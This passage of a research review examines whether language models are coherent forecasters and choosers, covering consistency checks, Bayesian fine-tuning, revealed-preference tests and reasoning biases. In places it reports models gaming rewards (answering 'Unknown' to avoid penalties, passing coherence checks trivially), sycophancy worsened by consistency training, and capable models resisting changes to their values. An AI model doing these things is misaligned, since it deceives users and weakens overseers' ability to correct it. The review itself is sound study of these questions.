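| Paraphrase | 0.013 before, 0.002 after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 and 0.013 before, 0.003 and 0.001 after | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 before, 0.007 after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

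Each correction made the forecasts more consistent on the check it targeted, but correcting for negation made them less accurate and much less consistent on some other checks. Violations of the conditional check, for example, rose from 0.062 to 0.131. This may be because the model handles negated questions badly, especially complicated ones, so the correction averages a decent forecast with a poor one.

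Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence improved the Brier score by about 0.01, but coherence may not be the reason. Averaging the answers to two wordings removes some noise, and the expected-evidence correction makes the model consider other events that could affect the outcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the expected-evidence correction with a model that reasons about the same related questions before it forecasts. They conclude that the corrections didn't reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on other checks.

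The experiment didn't include correcting for all ten checks at once. One round of this would take 49 model calls per question and cost about 2 cents, but each further round multiplies the number of calls, so four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster that satisfied every check would be more accurate.

### Why a guaranteed gain may not help

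These results are consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total error across the whole set of questions, though not necessarily on each one. For example, if a model gives 0.8 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, the nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35.

| Squared error | If the event happens: before | After | If it doesn't: before | After |
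|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the event | 0.04 | 0.1225 | 0.64 | 0.4225 |
| On its opposite | 0.25 | 0.1225 | 0.25 | 0.4225 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.89 | 0.845 |

The total error falls by 0.045 whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the error on the event itself triples, so someone who asked only about the event gets a worse forecast. ArbitrageForecaster reports only the forecast for the original question, so its users are in this position.

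The guaranteed gain can also be tiny. On Paleka and colleagues' measure, a model that gives 50% and 51% to an event and its opposite has about a hundredth of the guaranteed gain of one that gives 50% and 60%. ArbitrageForecaster corrects each question using a different group of related questions, so its final forecasts may not be coherent with each other. If they aren't, the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain from using them.

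### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Training could help more than correction if it changes how a model reasons. In an early example that Andrews mentions, Betz and Richardson (2023) took language models trained on synthetic data and made them more coherent by training them further on their own outputs.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) taught models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round the model picked one of three flights, which differed in departure time, length, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the user wanted. The user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences. The Bayesian program started by treating all 624 as equally likely and updated their probabilities after every choice.

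The researchers trained one copy of each model on the correct answers and another on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. They then measured how often each copy chose the right flight after five rounds of feedback. Random guessing would get 33%, and the Bayesian program got 81%.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
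|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Gemma learned more from Bayesian guesses, including wrong ones, than from correct answers. If a user has chosen one flight that was both cheap and direct, nobody can tell yet whether they care about the price or the stops. The correct answer in the next round therefore depends partly on something the model cannot know, while the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to new tasks such as hotel recommendations, where Gemma scored 37% without either kind of training, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses.

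This is good evidence that imitating a Bayesian program can make a model more accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, because the program was also built on correct assumptions about the task. A program built on the assumption that users choose the flight they like least could follow Bayes' rule perfectly, and a model that imitated it would presumably give terrible recommendations.

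With 500 real people, untrained models did well from the start, though they didn't improve over the rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. This heuristic works poorly for simulated users, whose preferences are spread evenly over all the possibilities, but it suits real travellers. Models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses also did better with real people than the program itself. The program treated every choice as a faithful sign of fixed preferences, but people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

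Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the trained Gemma models to find the source of the advantage. The copy trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian program's recommendations 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on correct answers. The researchers read each copy's beliefs about the user with probes, which are simple programs that extract information from a network's internal activity. When they transplanted the Bayesian copy's beliefs into the other copy, it matched the program more often, but still less often than the Bayesian copy did.

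The training seems to have improved both the beliefs and how the model turned them into recommendations. Because the researchers changed the beliefs directly, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation. But the transplanted beliefs were closer to the right ones for the task, so we can't credit the improvement to coherence alone.

### Training for stable beliefs

A coherent reasoner's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A forecaster who gives rain a 65% chance may plan to move to 80% if the barometer falls and to 50% if it doesn't. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her forecast is coherent, because the average of 80% and 50% is 65%. If she expected to end up at 70% on average, she should already be at 70%.

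In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models' coherence by having them answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Each answer could shift a coherent model's probabilities, but the shifts should average out. In an example with Llama 3.1, the average probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

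The researchers then trained the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones. They also tried starting the series with a few "seed" answers, obtained by asking the question normally. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. This table compares Llama before and after training, with five seed answers in each case. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

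| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| School science | 80.7% | 80.5% | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Common sense | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.197 | 0.067 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Calibration improved on two sets of questions and got worse on the third. The improvements are a little uncertain because the untrained model's probabilities came from a long series of answers and the trained model's came from the next token alone.

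A large rise in accuracy would have been surprising, since the model was trained to match its own later answers without access to the correct ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true.

### Training on outcomes instead

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accuracy and then checked whether it had become more coherent. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. On most questions the model had to name an answer and give its probability. The reward depended on what had really happened and included no measure of consistency.

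The model's forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated. On the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues, its average violation fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. (The article's main text gives 44%, but the detailed results don't support that figure.) Violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

This fits the idea that knowing more about the world makes a forecaster more coherent as a side effect. But the effect was modest, and the negation result shows that a model can become a better forecaster while getting worse at making the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

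### Passing the checks without knowing anything

Training on outcomes is slow when the outcomes are years away. A reward for coherence is attractive because a computer can calculate it immediately, without knowing what will happen. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit, along with similar measures for preferences, as a penalty during training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, make a broader case. Ordinary training judges each answer separately, so it can miss a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, a fault known as sycophancy. They would also score groups of related answers, for example by training the model to maximise

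ordinary training score + λ × consistency score

where λ sets how much consistency matters. They keep the ordinary score to prevent trivial solutions, and Andrews likewise doesn't want coherence to be the only goal.

Trivial strategies can pass the coherence checks. Answering 50% to every question passes most of the ten, and a forecaster can pass them all by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss. It then gives 50% to P, 25% to "P and Q", 75% to "P or Q", and 50% to "Q given P". These answers are coherent, but on the basic questions the forecaster scores no better than someone who knows nothing.

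Paleka and colleagues worry that a model trained for consistency would learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or having an adversary look for checks the model will fail. This should catch a model that has learned only a few particular rules. It could also catch the coin-toss forecaster, by asking about two candidates who can't both win an election. But the forecaster could then split its probability equally among the candidates, which would make it coherent again without it knowing anything about them. No coherence check can rule this out, so the training also needs information about the world.

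Another problem is that two conflicting answers can be made to agree by changing either one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly until the user mentions a wrong opinion, and then agrees with the user. Training for consistency could teach it to give the right answer both times or the wrong answer both times. Pres and colleagues cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model so that its behaviour and its stated rules match. If the model says it refuses a kind of request but complies, the training can succeed by making it refuse or by making it state a looser rule.

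Rewards based on outcomes can also encourage a model to avoid answering. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because this was safer than guessing. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced the share of these answers to about 4%.

### How to test whether coherence helps

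A convincing experiment would train identical copies of one model with different rewards. One copy would get a reward for coherence that contained no information about outcomes. Another would get the same questions and amount of training, but with a reward for giving the same answer whenever a question was repeated. Comparing the two would show how much of any improvement came from practice and less noise. Tsvilodub and colleagues used part of this design, since their two trained models differed only in the answers they learned from.

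The researchers would then score both copies on events that happened after the training. They should score each question separately, because making a group of related forecasts coherent guarantees some improvement in the group's total score.

Researchers would also have to check that the coherent copy hadn't just become more cautious. Suppose a model gives each of a set of events a 90% chance, but only 70% of them happen. Its Brier score on these is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If training moved all of these forecasts to 80%, the score would improve to 0.22, although the model would be no better at telling which events will happen. To make the comparison fair, researchers would therefore move the original model's forecasts towards 50%, by whatever amount gives the best score on a separate set of questions, and see whether the coherent copy still did better.

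The test would need about 10,000 independent questions to distinguish an average improvement of 0.002 from chance, if the difference between the two copies' squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. Researchers could learn more by training several copies with coherence rewards of different strengths. If stronger rewards made the copies more coherent on new kinds of checks but no more accurate, that would be good evidence that incoherence wasn't what had limited the model's accuracy.

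## Do language models choose as if they maximised expected utility?

We can score a forecast against what happened, but we can't mark a choice right or wrong without knowing what the chooser wants. Nobody knows in advance what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. Economists had the same problem with shoppers, and solved it by asking whether any set of values could explain everything a person chose.

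### Testing choices without knowing the values

Economists use a method called revealed preference to infer what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they infer she likes the first one more, because she could have bought the other and something extra.

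Suppose she has 100 points to spend in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Her basket | Cost of the other round's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 95 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 meat, 35 tomatoes | 80 |

In round 1 she chose one basket over a cheaper one, and in round 2 she chose the other basket even though the first was now cheaper. So she seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no consistent set of values can explain that.

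The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such cycles, including those with three or more baskets. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices like these satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. Roughly, "increasing" means that more is better, and "concave" means that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either.

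Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how badly someone fails. We count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost at most some fraction of the budget, and lower that fraction until the contradiction disappears. Here, the round 1 comparison stops counting once the fraction falls below 0.95, which removes the contradiction, so the shopper scores 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

A trader could profit from this seemingly small mistake by buying each basket at the other round's prices, for 175 points in total, and selling them to her for 200. Andrews describes indices based on this kind of profit. They avoid some problems with Afriat's index but can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

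GARP doesn't involve probabilities, so a chooser can pass without maximising expected utility. Suppose a forecaster can buy tickets that pay $10 if it rains and others that pay $10 if it stays dry. When she has $50 to spend and rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets $1, she buys 20 rain tickets and 10 dry ones. If extra money is never worth more to her when she is richer, she must think rain is more likely, since she paid twice as much per ticket to increase the larger payout. When she has $500 and the prices are swapped, she buys 100 rain tickets and 200 dry ones, so she must think dry weather is more likely.

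These choices satisfy GARP, because the second set of tickets would have cost $400 at the first prices, more than she had. But no single probability of rain explains both purchases. In 2015, Echenique and Saito worked out exactly when one set of probabilities and one such utility function can explain all of someone's choices of this kind. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) applies related tests to people's portfolios, but Andrews found no study applying them to language models.

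### An early high score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 a test much like the shopper's. In each set of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The researchers ran 100 sets for each of four pairs of goods and compared the results with those of people given the same tasks. They also tried two variations, one stating prices in points per unit instead of units per point, and the other offering a list of 11 baskets to choose from.

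| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, list of baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for someone else | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on the original version, but its scores fell sharply when the researchers presented the same budgets differently. People's scores fell too, though by less.

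The test is hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who picked baskets at random violated GARP. But with only two goods, checking pairs of baskets is enough to rule out longer cycles, so Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to be harder to pass.

GPT-3.5 may also have passed by following a very simple rule, splitting its points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. If a point bought three units of one good or one unit of the other, under this rule it would spend about 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. Chen and colleagues estimated its utility function for each of the four pairs of goods, and the estimates were almost identical and close to what this rule would produce. GPT-3.5 seemed to value someone else's money as much as its own, and to trade the two off just as it traded meat for tomatoes.

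That rule satisfies GARP perfectly. A model following it would buy equal amounts of both goods at the restated prices, whatever they cost, and the model's response to prices did nearly vanish for the risky assets and the delayed payments. But the rule can't fully explain the results, because buying equal amounts would also satisfy GARP, and the model's scores fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relied on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the question was unfamiliar. On either explanation, a high score shows that a utility function fits the choices, but not that the model weighed the goods against each other.

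### Ranking 500 states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

They then gave every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the model's answers as well as possible:

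P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random preferences would produce cycles 25% of the time. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60% of the time.

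*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten Llama models generally had transitive preferences, and that only versions trained for chat or to follow instructions violated transitivity.

### Making an option slightly better

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika's list. They made "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder about protecting a rare species might run from a token gesture to restoring its whole habitat.

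The researchers kept 100 ladders after discarding those whose order was unclear. They compared every version on each ladder with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. For each pairing of a ladder and a statement, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations passed for 59.5% of these pairings.

The researchers also checked how often the model was reliably more likely to choose the better versions. These are the results for the six models they tested with reasoning both off and on:

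| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Reliable upward trend, off | Reliable upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

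Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that size doesn't. The result for reasoning is less clear than it looks, because a model passes even if it rejects all seven versions every time. Such a model never becomes less likely to choose the statement as the statement improves. Rejecting every version may be coherent if the other statement is much better, but we learn little from it about how the model values the improvements. Reasoning reduced the share of reliable upward trends in all six models, so some of the extra passes may come from models becoming more decisive.

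When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They could evidently identify the better version, but their choices didn't always reflect the difference when they compared the versions with something else.

### Axioms, moods and menus

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms behind expected utility. Violations were widespread, but models that reasoned before answering had consistently fewer. With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost entirely by which paid more on average. The axioms don't require this, since an agent can satisfy them and still dislike risk.

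The researchers also told models to feel various emotions. This only slightly reduced their compliance with the axioms, but models told to feel mild fear never gambled. So a model can be fairly coherent under each set of instructions even if its preferences differ considerably between them.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and how much that return varied. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token in the usual way is equivalent to adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total. They could therefore read an open model's scores as utilities, without inferring them from many choices.

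Transitivity was nearly perfect, and the models consistently rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk than another. But moving an option to a different position could change its score, as could adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others.

A change in score affects the model's choice most when the options' scores are close. If option A scores 0.2 more than option B, and being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score, the model will choose A 67% of the time when A comes first and 43% when it comes second. If A scored 3 more, these figures would be 97% and 92%, and we would hardly notice the effect of order.

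Newer models also show the preference reversals that psychologists found in people. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 queries to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the paper's hypothetical example, a business has two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first lead, but in another session it puts a higher price on the second.

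### Do the choices follow the stated beliefs?

If a model maximises expected utility, evidence should affect its choices only by changing its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this to test models without assuming how the models valued outcomes. In four medical settings, they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, asked it what to do.

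Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and decides to treat half of them. If 20 of the treated patients turn out to have it, and only 10 of the untreated, the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities don't. A rational chooser who really believed every patient's chance was 30% might choose at random whom to treat, but couldn't pick out the sick ones.

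Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices contained extra information of this kind, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Rounding might explain some of it. A model that estimated 34% for one patient and 26% for another might report 30% for both and still treat them differently.

A model can also act differently on the same belief when the decision is described in a new way. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of describing decisions with identical payoffs: as a probability above which to act, as the losses from each kind of error, and as a bet. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses similar sets of problems. If an event is more than 20% likely, it is worthwhile on average to pay $100 to avoid losing $500 when it happens, and also to pay $100 for a ticket that pays $500 when it happens.

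According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a capable model's stated probability is a useful guide to which option it favours, but the model doesn't necessarily decide by applying the rule in the question to that number. A model that avoids bets might just dislike risk, so departing from the rule when betting isn't always a mistake.

### Why the studies disagree

Mazeika's and Ajayi's results differ less than they seem to. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often be far apart in value, so even a fairly erratic chooser would rank them consistently. The versions on a ladder are designed to be close in value, and a model has to get all six steps right to pass. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that a model failed only about 8% of steps.

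Many of those errors wouldn't form cycles either. Suppose a model chooses one version over a statement 90% of the time and a better version over the same statement 80% of the time. It fails the ladder test, but it still prefers both versions to the statement. A cycle appears only if the model chooses the better version over the statement less than 50% of the time.

So the largest models can have few preference cycles and still be unreliable about small improvements. It is less clear whether size helps. The middle-sized model did best in the GPT-5.4 family, but three models from one company are weak evidence against a trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models of very different ability.

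Mazeika and colleagues' method also hides the effect of position. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time once the researchers combine the results from both orders. Combining them is sensible if the researchers want to know what the model values, but someone who asks a question only once will get an answer that depends on the order. Buchanan and Foster measured this effect separately, which is partly why the models they tested look less consistent.

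Reasoning accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Tak's team found that reasoning reduced violations, while Buchanan and Foster gave their models no chance to reason. But reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency, as the results for GLM-4.5 show.

### Is it good for a model to pass?

A coherent model can have bad aims. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another. They modelled the value of N lives in each country as a × ln(N) + b and looked for numbers of lives with equal value. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were less willing to have their values changed, which would make bad values harder to correct.

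These exchange rates call for caution because each estimates the point where the model is indifferent, and small changes in presentation are most likely to change its choice there. "Ten to one" is better read as a rough estimate than as a precise policy that GPT-4o would follow, though a bias this large is still worrying.

Failing a test can also be reasonable. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This choice alone doesn't violate expected utility theory, because the model might think the unknown odds are worse than 50%. As with Ellsberg's urn, the choice would violate the theory only if the model made it whichever side of the unknown gamble it was offered. Even then, the model might just be cautious and judge each option by the worst odds it considers plausible.

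*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a more fundamental objection by disputing both that rational agents must maximise expected utility and that we should design or analyse AI systems on that assumption. One alternative it proposes is a tool-like system with "locally coherent" preferences, which no single utility function represents. For example, an assistant might compare flights consistently when booking a trip and treatments consistently when advising a doctor, without having any preference between a cheaper flight and a better treatment.

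This fits with Thornley's argument that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited. It also seems right for many systems people use, because a flight-booking assistant doesn't need to rank every possible state of the world. Andrews partly accommodates the objection by suggesting that testers give a model a fixed role and check its consistency only within that role. But that test still requires coherence within the role, and a booking assistant that preferred a different flight whenever the list changed order would be a bad tool on anyone's view.

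The best argument for coherence is that it makes a system's aims measurable. Suppose a medical model recommends treatment whenever it assigns a disease a probability above 20%. If it is maximising expected utility, its utilities must make failing to treat a sick patient four times as bad as treating a healthy one, because the expected harms are equal at the threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A hospital can then decide whether it agrees with that ratio. If rewording the question moves the threshold, the hospital has no single ratio to check.

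*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a way to infer a model's implicit values from its diagnostic decisions. Measuring a preference can also help developers change it. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and its choices then closely matched that target.

Coherence also makes a system harder to exploit. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that an opponent can use language models' incoherent probabilities to build Dutch books and their intransitive preferences to build money pumps. If the business with two sales leads let the model trade them, a rival could exploit the model with the same three trades that work on a person whose choices and prices conflict.

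Arkes and colleagues found only four experiments in which researchers exploited people's preference reversals like this, but in three of them the reversals became rare within nine rounds. A model that starts each session without a record of the last one can't learn from its losses in this way, so a rival could repeat the same trades until someone at the business noticed.

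## Are language models' reasoning biases errors, or do they fit an environment?

Preference reversals are one of many mistakes that psychologists first found in people and researchers later found in language models. Supporters of ecological rationality defend some human mistakes as side effects of rules that usually work well where people use them. Whether the same defence works for language models depends on which mistakes they make and what we count as their environment.

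### Falling for trick questions

The main test in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) was a set of 150 new puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

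| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (the davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Earlier and smaller models mostly gave answers unrelated to the trap, such as "a lot". So as the models improved, human-like mistakes first became more common and then nearly vanished, partly because the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra reduced the share of answers that fell for the trap from 80% to 29%, but raised the share with other errors from 15% to 43%. GPT-4 still got 88% right when it had to answer without writing out its working.

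In other early results, the models' errors looked less human. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic problems, including the Linda problem, ten times each. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time. GPT-3.5 made the most human-like mistakes, but these were only 22% of its answers, while 44% were wrong in some other way. One small Llama model explained that a game-show contestant would lose by keeping their door and win by switching, and then concluded that it made no difference. Individual models also often gave different answers when they were given the same problem again.

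The two studies are compatible. A puzzle's trap can work only on a model that understands the puzzle fairly well, and several models in the second study were weak. The second study also used well-known problems, which were probably in the models' training data along with their solutions.

### The mistakes that remain

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*. They combined questionnaires, puzzles and games from six fields and compared models with published results for people. The stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, did better than people on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on most of the tests of decision biases. People did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, and in most of the strategic games.

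Some of these scores are weak evidence of how a model reasons. Several of the tests are self-report questionnaires, and a model that describes itself as a rational decision-maker may just be repeating a flattering phrase. Zhou and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the tests in training.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, reduced that problem by having a computer generate 383 new logic problems. They used a theory of human reasoning called the erotetic theory, from a Greek word for questioning. According to this theory, people treat a set of alternatives as a question and the next piece of information as its answer. Here is one of the theory's standard examples:

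- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In earlier research, about 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. That conclusion doesn't follow, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally has a king. The king matches the first alternative, so people dismiss the second too soon.

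Richardson and colleagues generated only problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and tested 38 models on them. The average model got 40.6% right, and stronger models, as ranked by users' votes, did no better overall. But stronger models' errors were more likely to be the ones the theory predicts for people, though the correlation was modest (0.36). *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) had earlier found a similar rise within one family of models, from 18% human-like fallacies in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

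This could be the first half of the pattern that Hagendorff and colleagues found, in which models start falling into a trap as they improve and learn to avoid it only as they improve further. One of the 38 models already got 91.7% right. The newest models tested were from early 2025, and the researchers limited the reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thinking, so current systems may well do better.

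*OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule, which the typical answer to the Linda problem breaks, and on whether their probabilities move in the right direction as a cause gets stronger. It found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule in English, but their probabilities moved the wrong way in 29% to 33% of comparisons on the second test. Training may have taught the models to avoid the conjunction fallacy because it is far more famous than the other mistake. The second test may also be harder, because a slightly stronger cause should change a probability only slightly, so a small error can reverse the order.

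Newer models still show other biases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a study by Lou and Sun in which the stronger GPT models continued to anchor on a suggested number even when told to ignore it, although other researchers found less anchoring in reasoning models. Jhang tried to reduce five kinds of bias in models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference, but only one difference was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was an increase in error.

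### Wrong in logic, sensible in conversation

Some of these mistakes would be reasonable replies to a person. Suppose Linda's description gives her a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 80% of bank tellers like her are feminists. The chance that she is a feminist bank teller is then 4%, so "bank teller" is more probable. But someone who hears "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The chance of that is 1%, so on this reading the usual answer, "bank teller and feminist", is correct.

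The same applies to the card problem. If a friend lists two possibilities and then mentions a fact that belongs to one of them, she is probably telling you which one is true. Richardson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the statements significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models, and turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies into correct answers. The order doesn't change what follows logically from the statements, but in conversation a remark that comes before a question is less likely to be an answer to it.

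Questions with a false premise show the limits of this defence. Hagendorff and colleagues asked models and people questions such as these:

- How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?
- Which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?
- Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?

Someone who asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark has probably confused him with Noah, and "two" still tells them what they wanted to know. "Gaudí" is also a useful answer to a question about who designed a church in Barcelona, even if the question names the wrong city, though a better reply would also correct the city. But whales have no gills, so when a question assumes they do, any answer that names a body part is false and leaves the person more confused. In the study, 64% of people gave the tempting kind of answer to questions like these, one that accepts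 the false premise.

Hagendorff and colleagues describe quick, intuitive thinking as essential to everyday life because it lets people decide with little effort. That is a good defence of answering the Moses question quickly, but a poor one when the premise matters. If a patient asks how many days of antibiotics will cure a cold, "seven" is a fluent and cooperative reply, but antibiotics don't work on colds. A lawyer who asks which court overturned a ruling needs to be told if the ruling still stands. In both cases, a model that accepts the false premise has failed at the task, even if its reply would sound natural in casual conversation.

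### Traces of next-word prediction

Looking at the problem a model was built to solve can also help make sense of its mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares models with animals such as Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again. These birds do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Since language models learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do best on common tasks whose answers are probable text, even where that probability should make no difference.

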